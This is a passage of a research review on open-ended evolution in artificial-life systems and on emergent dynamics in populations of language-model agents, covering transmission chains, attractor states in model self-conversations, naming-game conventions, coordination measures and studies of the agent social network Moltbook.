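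They built a world called Chromaria to test the conditions. Its creatures have coloured bodies and neural networks that respond to the colours around them. Each creature gets one attempt to plant itself, which succeeds if its colours are close enough to those under its sensors. A planted creature stays in place and eventually reproduces. At first only the coloured border of the world offers suitable places, but every planted body adds colours on which later creatures can plant.

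In the first experiment, Soros and Stanley made the creatures unable to sense one another, so that planted bodies no longer created opportunities. They ran ten of these worlds and ten normal ones for 50,000 reproductions each. The normal populations spread inwards from the border and diversified, whereas the others never grew beyond the initial state of the world. The creatures' paths also varied much more in the normal worlds. Their average variance in position was 1,273 compared with 380 for one starting creature, and 1,579 compared with 625 for another. This is fair evidence that the creatures used the opportunities that others created. However, the change almost guaranteed some loss of variety, because it removed most of the places where a creature could have planted. A wide range of paths also doesn't show that new ones kept appearing.

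In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) varied how closely a creature's colours had to match the ground for it to reproduce. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions. They divided the possible body colours into 216 bins and counted how many the population filled.

| Match required | Runs | Average bins filled | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
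| 95% | 10 | 51 | very little change |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | steady, orderly change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | the widest range of behaviour, with less order |
| No requirement | 10 | 216 | early chaos, then stagnation |

With no requirement, every creature had offspring whatever it did, so selection no longer preserved the ability to plant. Eventually no creature tried to plant, although every attempt would have succeeded. This happened in all ten runs, which is strong evidence that Chromaria needs some requirement. The evidence that the looser requirements produced open-ended evolution is weaker, because this measure cannot detect further progress once a population has filled all 216 bins. Neither experiment tested the creatures' freedom to choose their interactions or the absence of a limit on complexity.

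### Competing explanations of stalling

Evolving programs may stop producing anything new because their medium is too simple to hold more complexity. Agents in the Tree of Life Simulation inherit a short list of traits, such as speed and lifespan, and sensors that detect these traits in others. The values can grow, but evolution cannot invent a new kind of trait. This could explain the simulation's failure, but de Pinho and Sinapayen did not test the explanation by varying the traits. Chromaria shows that a richer medium is not enough. Its genetic encoding has no built-in limit on complexity, yet its populations stagnated when they had no requirement to meet or no new places to plant. In Geb, useful components kept accumulating even in networks of at most 20 nodes.

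Experiments better support the explanation that programs stagnate because their environment is fixed. In Avida, the most successful programs ran out of rewarded functions to learn, and in Chromaria, evolution stalled when creatures could not make new places for one another. Maley sees a similar problem in Tierra, where, after the first parasites, new programs mostly replaced old ones instead of finding unused resources, so diversity did not grow much. Changing the environment from outside may not help, as Stout and Spector found when they changed the goals at regular intervals. They concluded that innovation must always be necessary while earlier adaptations remain useful. Frequent arbitrary changes tend to make what a population has already learned less useful.

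The way a system produces variants can also hold it back. Echo showed no adaptive activity when the mutation rate was near zero, where one genotype persisted almost all the time, or near one, where nearly every child differed from its parent and selection could not preserve anything. Choosing a better rate may not remove every limit. Standish (2000) found in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* that changing the mutation rate in Ecolab, a mathematical model of an evolving ecology, changed the class of behaviour, but diversity remained bounded. Standish traced this to the mutation operator, which roughly preserves how densely species are connected. Diversity could keep growing only if evolution made these connections sparser over time. This explanation is specific and can be checked, but it concerns only one model.

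Finally, the runs may be too short or the worlds too small. Maley argues that life on Earth is still in its growth phase, since most of the sunlight that reaches the planet goes unused, whereas artificial worlds fill up almost at once. Geb provides direct evidence that size matters. In one failed run, the only surviving species had stopped reproducing. When Channon added a few agents from other runs, they quickly displaced it, so the rules and the medium had not been the obstacle. The grid of 400 squares was too small to support a second species that could have taken over. Bejjani and colleagues likewise found that larger worlds made extinction rarer and new behaviour more reliable. Longer runs have helped less. In the same study, one population barely changed for 1.8 million steps, and Chromaria's strictest worlds changed little over hundreds of thousands of reproductions. In the Tree of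 Life Simulation, the normalized totals tended to fall as the runs went on, which one would not expect if evolution were merely slow.

These explanations can all be true of the same system, and researchers have rarely varied more than one factor at a time. The evidence that a fixed environment causes stagnation is the most direct, but much of it comes from Chromaria, which was designed so that creatures depend on one another's bodies.

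### From genes to texts and tools

In a population of language-model agents, the model's weights usually stay fixed, so only the texts, memory files and tools that agents pass on can evolve. Text and program code can hold very complex structures, so the medium is unlikely to be the first obstacle to novelty. Agents can also change their environment, but only if they can share what they make and it lasts. A program that one agent writes may then give later agents something new to do, much as a planted body does in Chromaria.

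The production of variants is harder to judge. A model with fixed weights has a fixed way of turning one text into the next, but its changes are very different from random mutations. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which a language model proposes changes to programs that control simulated robots. This method explores designs much faster than random changes do. The knowledge that makes a model's changes useful may also make them alike. If a model rewrites every text in its own style, variety could shrink even when selection favours no text over another.

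A neutral shadow could detect this. On the message board with subject tags, for example, the components might be posting habits. A habit would count as present only while agents were using it, because an unread rule can stay in an archive forever without being useful. The shadow would have the same number of posts, replies and deletions, and the same model would write the replies, but software would choose at random which posts agents see and which disappear. If tags lasted only on the real board, selection would explain them better than chance or the model's own tendencies. Regular resets of the shadow would matter here too, because two boards can soon be discussing quite different things.

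Researchers would have to decide when two texts count as the same component, since agents paraphrase. Channon had a milder version of this problem in Geb, where different genes could have the same effect, and he partly solved it by ignoring the parts of each rule that mutated most freely. Researchers would also need to track outside material. Channon distinguishes self-contained systems from those with continuing human input, such as the global economy. Agents that browse the web belong in the second group, because they could show unbounded activity just by importing what people write.

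The early studies of agent societies, *Generative Agents* and *Project Sid*, used neither activity statistics nor a shadow population with random copying. Novelty measures alone, such as the scores used in the agent world TerraLingua, cannot replace a shadow population, because drift also produces novelty.

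## What happens when language models only exchange text?

The simplest experiments on interacting language models have no scarcity, no selection through agent death, and no shared record that outlasts the run, so researchers can see what exchanging text does by itself. In most of these experiments, either the text drifts towards an attractor or the agents agree on a convention.

### Passing a text down a chain

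In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had language models pass text along a chain. The first model in each chain received an instruction and a text written by a person. Each later model received only the same instruction and the previous model's output. The researchers ran five 50-step chains for each combination of six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions, or 1,800 chains in all.

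The instructions differed in how much freedom they gave. One told the model to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, another to take inspiration from it for a new text, and the loosest to continue it. At every step, software measured four properties:

- toxicity, the probability a classifier assigns to the text being rude or disrespectful
- positivity, a score for the sentiment of its words
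- difficulty, an estimate based on sentence length and the share of difficult words
- length in characters

Toxicity soon fell to almost zero. Positivity kept much of its original spread when the models rephrased texts, but changed more under the looser instructions. On average, texts got shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini.

Perez and colleagues measured the pull of an attractor by fitting a straight line that predicts a property at step 50 from its value in the starting text: final = I + s × initial. If the slope s is 0.2, two texts that start 10 points apart end about 2 points apart. Further rounds of 50 steps would keep shrinking the gap, and the values would approach a fixed point at I/(1 − s). The researchers call this point the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. The chain preserves the differences between starting texts at a strength of 0 and erases them at a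 strength of 1.

Every combination had an attractor by this definition, but any slope between −1 and 1 qualifies, so the strength of each attractor is more informative. Attraction was strongest when models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. It was also stronger for toxicity than for the other three properties. In another experiment, the researchers changed only how much variation the instruction allowed, and looser instructions again gave stronger attraction. This matters for populations that nobody directs, because their instructions are usually loose.

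This method cannot find two attractors, however, because a straight line has at most one fixed point. With the Llama 3 models, the positivity scores gathered around two separate values, so a single attractor position describes them badly.

The first step of a chain was often a poor predictor of the rest. When the instruction was to take inspiration, Mistral-7B initially produced less toxic text than Llama-3-8B, but after nine steps Llama-3-8B was much less toxic. Perez and colleagues also compared two base models with versions further trained to follow instructions. The extra training appeared to strengthen the attractor for toxicity, weaken the one for difficulty, and move the one for length towards shorter texts. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so we can infer little about current models from the positions of their attractors, though the method should still apply.

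### Why the starting text stops mattering

Each model in a chain receives only the most recent text, so earlier texts can affect its output only through that text. A process with this property is called a Markov chain, and a two-state version is enough to show where the attractor comes from.

Suppose that every text is either friendly or hostile. When the model rewrites a friendly text, the result is hostile with probability a = 0.02. When it rewrites a hostile one, the result is friendly with probability b = 0.30. If pₙ is the probability that the text is friendly after n steps, then:

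pₙ₊₁ = (1 − a)pₙ + b(1 − pₙ) = b + (1 − a − b)pₙ

The solution is pₙ = π + (1 − a − b)ⁿ(p₀ − π), where π = b/(a + b). Here π is 0.30/0.32, or 93.75%, and each step multiplies the distance between pₙ and π by 0.68.

| Step | Chance of a friendly text, friendly start | Chance of a friendly text, hostile start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 98% | 30% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 91.8% |
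| 50 | 93.75% | 93.75% |

The starting text affects the solution only through p₀, and its influence fades with every step. The end state depends on the ratio of a to b, which is the model's bias under that instruction. Testing single rewrites would not reveal this end state, because a hostile text has only a 30% chance of becoming friendly in one step.

The example also helps to interpret the measurements of Perez and colleagues. The slope they fitted corresponds to (1 − a − b)⁵⁰, and the position of their attractor corresponds to π. A stricter instruction that made both kinds of change ten times rarer would leave π at 93.75%, but about a fifth of the original gap would remain after 50 steps. Attraction would be weaker even though the destination was the same. (In the actual experiments, the destination sometimes moved as well. Texts ended up more positive under the two looser instructions.)

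The probabilities converge, but a single chain can keep changing forever. In the example, about one text in sixteen is still hostile at any late step. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for real text. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each of 450 paragraphs 50 times in a row. Whole paragraphs rarely recurred word for word, but individual sentences often did. For paragraphs from the BookSum collection, the chains produced 26.7 different sentences for each original sentence. If the paragraphs kept roughly the same number of sentences, about half of the sentences written were repeats.

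The starting text can still matter. If a model copied every text exactly, a and b would both be zero and the text would never change. With more than two states, texts may form separate groups with no route between them, and the starting text then determines which group the chain ends up in. Some loops may not settle on the relevant timescale. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes work by Tacheny distinguishing loops that contract towards an attractor from loops that keep exploring.

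Small models can get stuck repeating the same text. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues (2024) fed three models their own output until the same text kept returning at regular intervals. Across 15 runs each, this took a median of 13 steps for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 21 steps for one with 1.1 billion. Mistral, with 7 billion, took an average of 191 steps. The repeated texts were often offers of help. Mistral tended to change a word or two each time ("essential" became "vital"), so its meaning settled before its wording.

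Stenzel and colleagues compare these texts to the self-copying functions in AlChemy. The comparison is partly fair, because each text causes the model to produce the same text again. But a text fed back to a single model doesn't compete with other texts. It persists because the model happens to return it, whereas a self-copying program in a soup spreads by overwriting other programs. The researchers also ran a soup of five prompts and two models, in which the texts became nearly identical, but five prompts are too few to show much about competition.

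A related process occurs when each generation of a model trains on text written by the previous one. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) followed Llama-2 through ten such generations. Runs with different random seeds converged on similar statistics, including more regular word forms and fewer kinds of construction. The paper interprets this end state as the model's "prior", the language the model is biased toward before it receives any particular data. This is only an analogy to a chain in which the model stays fixed, because retraining changes the model. In both cases, though, the end state reflects the model more than the input.

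### Two copies of a model in conversation

In a conversation, unlike in a chain, both participants can see everything written so far. The AI company Anthropic connected two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom," according to the model's May 2025 system card, a report on its testing. In 90–100% of interactions, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other at length and turned to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or nearly empty messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

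Anthropic calls this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it arose without intentional training for such behaviour. It depended heavily on the set-up. When the copies could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, usually after the philosophy and gratitude but before the spiritual phase. In automated safety tests, where the model had a task or role to carry out, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. This fits the finding from transmission chains that a tighter task weakens the attraction.

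Nobody has established the cause. Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) offers one explanation, which *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises as the repeated amplification of small biases. In this account, each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. If every reply were 5% warmer than the last, warmth would more than quadruple in 30 turns. This could explain how a conversation ends up so far from anything the model would write in its first reply, but not why it ended up on spiritual themes, since a tendency to agree could have amplified many others.

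Other models settle into different patterns. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes 30-turn conversations started from five open-ended openings. Two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and refine them endlessly. When the topic was rock climbing, they began normally, then turned to writing a one-line answer to an argument about climbing grades, and eventually repeated "Different gym, different scale" to each other. In a follow-up test, the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, forbade frameworks, protocols, version numbers and similar habits. The models still built a branching decision procedure by turn 22 of an open-ended conversation. With the same prohibitions and climbing as the topic, they stayed on climbing in all three runs, but discussed it in the style of an engineering diagnosis.

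The post also followed OLMo, an open model, through successive stages of training:

- **Late in supervised fine-tuning,** in which a model learns from example answers, every conversation locked into two alternating messages, mostly polite offers of help.
- **After preference training,** which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, conversations became more varied and included programming tutorials and developing stories.
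- **During reinforcement learning,** which rewards a model's own successful answers, early versions discussed physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four of five conversations consisted of short meditative phrases.

The evidence is thin, with about five conversations per version, and the post found no single end state in OLMo's released versions. But comparing versions of one model gives more direct evidence that training determines the end state than comparing different companies' models, which differ in many ways at once. The results for Claude Opus 4.5, which became less stuck than the others, are less reliable. The commenter wyatt_walls noticed that the two copies appeared to identify both speakers as AI systems immediately, which suggests that the system prompt differed from the one given in the post.

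Anthropic later repeated its experiment with several Claude models, using 200 conversations for each. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on the results, gives the most common topic:

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
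| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | about 50% |

The figure for Opus 4 is far below the 90–100% in its system card, probably because a conversation can touch on consciousness without having it as the main topic. According to *Section 7* of the same notes, 55% of the Mythos Preview conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself, not in bliss or strings of emoji. Only certain models therefore reached the spiritual end state, but looping is more general, since it also occurred in GPT-5.2 and OLMo.

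Ko and Geiping tested what happens when the two models differ. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and converted each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style. When each model debated a copy of itself, the messages of different models started in a shared region and then separated. Each model's final messages were closer to one another than to those of any other model. The pattern remained when the researchers assigned no sides and simply asked the models to discuss the topics.

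They then paired different models and measured how far each one moved. On their scale, 0 is where a model ends up when it talks to a copy of itself, and 1 is where its partner ends up when the partner does the same. GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 of the way on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only 0.27. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does. On average, paired models ended up about 24% closer together than in their separate self-conversations, so most pairs only partly converged. Much of the movement was in directions unrelated to the partner's usual end point. A mixed population would therefore not simply settle at the average of its members' usual end points.

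These debates were short, and the numbers mostly measure how the models wrote. Two agents that write alike may still disagree. For example, Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive position even as its messages became more like its partner's.

### Agreeing on a name

Nothing in a chain or an open conversation tells a model whether its text was a success. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, added this kind of feedback. They used the naming game, a standard model of how a group can come to share a word without a leader. The usual version had 24 agents and ten possible names, each a single letter:

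1. Software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, the ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five games. The record shows its own choices, its partners' choices and the points it received.
3. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The software adds the result to both agents' records and picks another pair.

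The prompt tells an agent to maximise its own points, given how its partner behaves, and to examine its past games. It does not mention a population, so no agent has a reason to seek general agreement.

At first, agents rarely matched. For a while several letters were about equally common, and then one quickly took over. With three of the four models tested, every population had agreed on a letter by about round 15. Populations of Llama-2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations also reached agreement when the researchers increased their size to 200 agents or the pool to 26 letters. Larger populations needed about as many rounds as smaller ones, but each of their rounds included more games.

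Once a population had agreed on a name, it kept using it. Nobody had assigned that name, so this is a small case of self-organization, although the prompt included the goal of matching. The same agents took part throughout, so it remains open whether newcomers would have learned the convention. In the more complex setting of *GlossoGen* (2026), new agents could learn many of the languages that earlier agents had developed, even when those languages looked inscrutable.

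Populations settled on some names more often than others. When the pool contained the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, which single agents with no history also strongly preferred. More surprisingly, populations also favoured certain names when single agents had no detectable preference. Given only the letters Q and M, single agents running Llama-3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with an even chance, but populations of the same agents favoured M.

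Ashery and colleagues traced this collective bias to how agents responded to their first few games. The table shows their measurements for an agent's third game, regrouped so that each row pairs a history with the same history after Q and M are swapped. "Q–M" means that the agent chose Q and its partner chose M. If the agent treated the letters alike, the two chances of choosing M in each row would add up to 100%.

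| History | Chance of M | Mirror image | Chance of M | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q–M, then M–Q | 54.9% | M–Q, then Q–M | 84.8% | 139.7% |
| Q–Q, then Q–M | 93.6% | M–M, then M–Q | 15.9% | 109.5% |
| M–M, then M–M | 99.9% | Q–Q, then Q–Q | 1.1% | 101.0% |
| Q–M, then M–M | 100.0% | M–Q, then Q–Q | 0.4% | 100.4% |

The average over all eight histories is 56.3%, so M has a clear lead by the third game. Nearly four-fifths of that lead comes from the top row, where agents had failed to match in both earlier games. These agents were slightly more likely than not to choose M in one case and very likely to in the other.

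Ashery and colleagues describe this as a bias that single agents lack, which is true of agents with an empty record. But a researcher could find the same bias in one isolated agent by giving it invented histories, so the bias comes from the model, and interaction creates the situations that reveal it. Testing each agent with a single question will still miss the bias.

The researchers also tested how hard a convention is to overturn. They started with a population that had agreed on one of two names and added agents that always used the other. Earlier experiments with people had found a tipping point at about 25% of the group. For language models, it ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%. Displacing the name that populations favoured took more opponents than displacing its rival. In Llama-3.1 populations, the bias was so strong that agents abandoned the weaker name even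 without opponents.

### How matching turns a small lead into a convention

The payoffs explain why a lead should grow. Suppose a share x of the population chooses M and the rest choose Q. An agent that chooses M expects 100x − 50(1 − x) points, and one that chooses Q expects 100(1 − x) − 50x, so M's advantage is 300(x − ½) points. At x = 55%, the expected score is 32.5 for M and 17.5 for Q, so an agent that knew the share would do best to choose M every time rather than 55% of the time.

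Agents see only their own games. As a simplification, suppose that each one remembers three partners and chooses the name that most of them used. In a large population, the share choosing M in the next round is the probability that at least two of the three partners chose M:

x′ = 3x² − 2x³

A 55% share then grows to 57.5% after one round, 73.7% after four and 99.9% after eight. A share of exactly half would stay there, but any small chance deviation would push it towards 0% or 100%. If each agent instead copied one remembered partner, the expected share would stay at 55%. One name would still eventually win by chance, as in a neutral control, but the expected number of rounds would grow roughly in proportion to the population. The larger populations in the experiment were not noticeably slower, which suggests that agents amplified the lead rather than copying at random.

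Early in the game, the real agents behaved more like copiers. In the data with two names, an agent that had matched in its first game kept its name 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed switched 97.3% of the time. With only two names, this is the same as copying the last partner. When an agent using Q meets one using M, both fail and both switch, so the number using each name stays the same. The measured share choosing M barely changed, from 50.8% in the first game to 48.7% in the second. Amplification must therefore come later, when agents have several past games to consider and their unequal responses to failure begin to favour one name.

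The equations also show why chains and naming games end differently. In the two-state chain, the next value is a linear function of the present one, with a single resting point that every starting text leads to. In the naming game, the function is S-shaped, with a stable resting point at each end, so early chance events can decide the outcome, and matching then preserves it. Nothing in a chain preserves an early outcome this way, because no model gains or loses anything when the next one changes its text.

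Both an attractor and a convention can lead everyone in a population to write the same thing. Repeated runs from varied starting points can help to tell them apart, because an attractor gives the same result each time, while a convention can differ between runs. The distinction is less clear when the model's bias is strong. If populations choose A in every run, or abandon a name that everyone shares, then rewarding agents for matching mainly helps them reach the outcome that the model's bias already favors.

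### Coordination that individuals do not explain

Members of a group can also coordinate by doing different things. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested for this with a guessing game in which agents exchange even less information than in the naming game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not know how many others are playing or what the others guessed, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

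Identical behaviour does not work well here. If ten agents always choose the same number as one another, their total is always a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 55. They may also all lower their guesses after "too high" and raise them after "too low", so that the total swings back and forth. The group needs some agents to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several agents carry jointly but none carries alone. Two coin tosses give a simple example. If someone wins whenever the coins match, neither coin alone reveals anything about the result, but the two together determine it. One of Riedl's measures applies this idea to the group's error, V:

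S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here I is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess in round t. S is positive when the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the agents' guesses do when each guess is measured separately and the amounts are added. If several guesses carry the same information, the sum counts it more than once, so S can be negative even when there is synergy.

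Short games can produce positive values by chance, so as a control, Riedl recalculated the measures on shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess, to remove stable roles. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which kept its individual pattern but broke its alignment with the others.

The main experiment used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

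The evidence for synergy under the plain rules is mixed. Only about 3.5% of groups passed the test based on S at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. However, the pooled result over all groups was highly significant, as was a second measure based on pairs of agents. Groups may tend slightly towards synergy in general, but these results do not show that a typical group was coordinating.

The effect of the prompts is clearer. Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. Corrected for bias and trends over time, this measure was about zero with plain rules and with personas alone, but clearly positive when agents with personas were also told to consider one another. Personas made agents more distinct from one another, and the added instruction made them more distinct still. With that instruction, adding a third agent's guesses to those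 of the best pair barely improved the prediction, so the coordination was mainly alignment between pairs of agents.

The order in these groups therefore came partly from the prompt, and it brought little measurable benefit. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The estimated effect of the added instruction on success through higher synergy was small and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). Among the other models Riedl tried, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Some Qwen3 agents failed because they got stuck in endless loops of reasoning about the ambiguous feedback and what the others might be thinking.

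## Did the agents on the social network Moltbook become a society?

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Unlike the software in the naming game, it doesn't choose each agent's partner or award points for matching. It works much like the human forum Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, reply to posts and comments, and vote them up or down. Its rules allow people only to watch.

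### Who was on Moltbook?

People own the agents and usually run them with OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps a language model working on the owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an owner adds an agent to Moltbook by installing a file of instructions and confirming the agent by email and with a post on X. A scheduler called the heartbeat then wakes the agent, by default every 30 minutes. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

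Moltbook's homepage once advertised more than 2.8 million agents (*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, 2026), but De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted only 184,909 that posted or commented between 27 January and 6 October (*Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, 2026). They also cite the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, or about 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no X account linked to more than one agent and concluded there were no bot farms. But 71% of the X accounts had neither a picture nor a description, so one person could have opened many of them.

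People could also write the posts themselves. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that anyone with an API key, the code that gives a program access to the site, could post as any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia consider it implausible that people controlled most interactions, given how many there were. Their argument is reasonable for statistics over millions of comments, but people could still have been behind individual striking episodes such as the agents' lobster-themed religion.

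Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite. By then the initial surge in activity had ended. About 124,000 agents were active each week at the peak, but fewer than a tenth as many were active later in the year. In early October the site still received roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active each day.

### A stable average of varied posts

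Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, asked whether taking part in Moltbook changed the agents. They define AI socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in an AI-only society, beyond any change caused by the agent's own drift or outside events. Their data contain 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments and end on 8 February, less than two weeks after the launch.

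They first looked for convergence across the whole site, starting with phrases of one to five words. A phrase counts as active from the day it first appears to the day it last appears. The birth rate is the share of active phrases that are new that day, and the death rate is the share of the previous day's active phrases that never appear again. The birth rate fell after the first days but stayed above zero, while the death rate rose and then fluctuated, so the vocabulary kept changing. The short window exaggerates both trends, because every phrase is new on the first day, and a phrase last seen on 6 February counts as dead even if agents used it again on the 9th, after the data ends.

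Li, Li and Zhou compared the meanings of posts by converting each post into a list of numbers, as Ko and Geiping did with debate messages. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The average posts of different days were almost identical, with a similarity close to 1, but individual posts remained quite unlike one another.

These two results are compatible, as a small example shows. Suppose every post concerns exactly one of three unrelated subjects:

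| | Technology | Philosophy | Money | Average post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 posts | 100 posts | 100 posts | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |
| Tuesday | 110 posts | 100 posts | 90 posts | (0.367, 0.333, 0.300) |

The two averages have a similarity of 0.997. But a Monday post and a Tuesday post share a subject only a third of the time, so the average similarity between posts is 0.333. In general, if c₁ and c₂ are the averages of two days and every post's list has length 1, then:

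average similarity between posts = |c₁| × |c₂| × cos(c₁, c₂)

When posts vary, their vectors partly cancel out in the average, which makes the average vectors short. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so it can be close to 1 no matter how varied the posts are.

Agents that never read one another would produce the same pattern if their mix of subjects stayed the same. With N posts a day and an average similarity s between posts, the averages for any two days have a similarity of about s / (s + (1 − s)/N). For s = 0.1, this is 0.69 with 20 posts a day and 0.999 with 10,000. The comment network has only 19 agents on 28 January, compared with 19,753 on 2 February, so some of the early "stabilization" may result from larger samples.

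Li, Li and Zhou also measured how similar each post was to its ten nearest neighbours from the same day. The similarity rose for about three days and then levelled off. The site as a whole did not collapse into a few repeated themes, unlike the conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4.

### Feedback, partners and leaders

The definition of socialization concerns individual agents, so Li, Li and Zhou next took each agent with at least ten posts and compared the first half of its posts with the second. Most agents had changed little. The changes went in unrelated directions, and agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it. Comparing agents with the site's average would miss those that adapted to different communities, for example if one moved towards the style of a coding submolt and another towards that of a philosophy submolt.

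They tested the effect of votes by dividing each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten. In each group they found the three posts with the best scores and the three with the worst, then checked where the next ten posts lay. Their measure is:

net progress = increase in distance from the low-scoring posts − increase in distance from the high-scoring posts

A positive value means the agent wrote more like its successes and less like its failures. The values centred on zero and looked the same after the researchers shuffled the votes. But Zerhoudi and colleagues, who studied a longer period, found that 53.9% of posts received no upvotes. Many groups of ten probably contained ties, so the agents may have had little feedback to learn from.

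Commenting on a post did not visibly change what an agent posted afterwards either. Its next 20 posts were no closer to that post than its previous 20 had been, and the result was much the same for random posts it had not commented on.

Finally, Li, Li and Zhou looked for lasting leaders. They used PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if other high-scoring agents comment on its posts. The top few agents' share of the total score dropped sharply after the first days, and the leaders changed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, five of those drew specific recommendations, and only one drew valid ones. This is weak evidence that agents lacked shared points of reference, because two-thirds of the requests received no comments, compared with 19% of posts in the dataset.

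Li, Li and Zhou conclude that large numbers of agents and frequent interaction are not enough for socialization. This seems right for these two weeks, since several different measures agree. They also attribute the lack of socialization to the absence of a shared social memory, but they did not test that explanation.

### Why the statistics resemble those of human forums

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found more resemblance to human communities in a study first released in February and extended in October to cover eight months. Most posts drew almost no comments, while a few drew enormous discussions. For the larger discussions, the number of posts with n comments fell roughly as n to the power −2.2, compared with about −1.7 to −1.9 on Reddit. A few submolts likewise received most of the posts, and interest in a post faded in much the same way as on Twitter.

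None of this requires agents to change one another. Suppose a share p of all contributions to a forum are new posts and the rest are comments. Suppose also that the feed shows busy posts more often, so that a post's chance of receiving the next comment is proportional to one plus the number it already has. The number of posts with n comments then falls as n to the power −(1 + 1/(1 − p)). Moltbook had about 4.2 million posts and, excluding spam, very roughly 10 million comments, so p is about 0.3 and the exponent about −2.4. This model is too simple, since it ignores the aging of posts, but its exponent is close to the measured value and doesn't depend on what the agents write.

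The curve that suggests fading interest is even easier to reproduce. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia measured the percentage growth in a post's total number of comments in each half-hour. Suppose a post receives exactly one comment every half-hour. After one hour it has 2 comments, so the next one adds 50%. After ten hours it has 20, so the next one adds 5%. Growth has fallen in inverse proportion to the post's age, the pattern reported for Twitter, even though interest has stayed constant. On Moltbook growth fell somewhat faster than this, and most posts went quiet within hours, so interest did fade. But a curve of this shape is little evidence of how agents affect one another.

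Upvotes on Moltbook differed from the human pattern. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it had only about six times as many. The researchers ruled out several explanations, including downvotes, the poster's standing and contentious subjects, but the cause remains unknown.

Another study by some of the same researchers supports the view that imitation can produce such regularities. In June 2026, thousands of agents discovered a small public wiki that they could edit while taking a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reproduced much of the pattern in what the agents wrote, using three simple models in which agents copy what they see. Copying is a kind of influence, but it doesn't necessarily change an agent in a lasting way.

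### Little conversation, and a checklist

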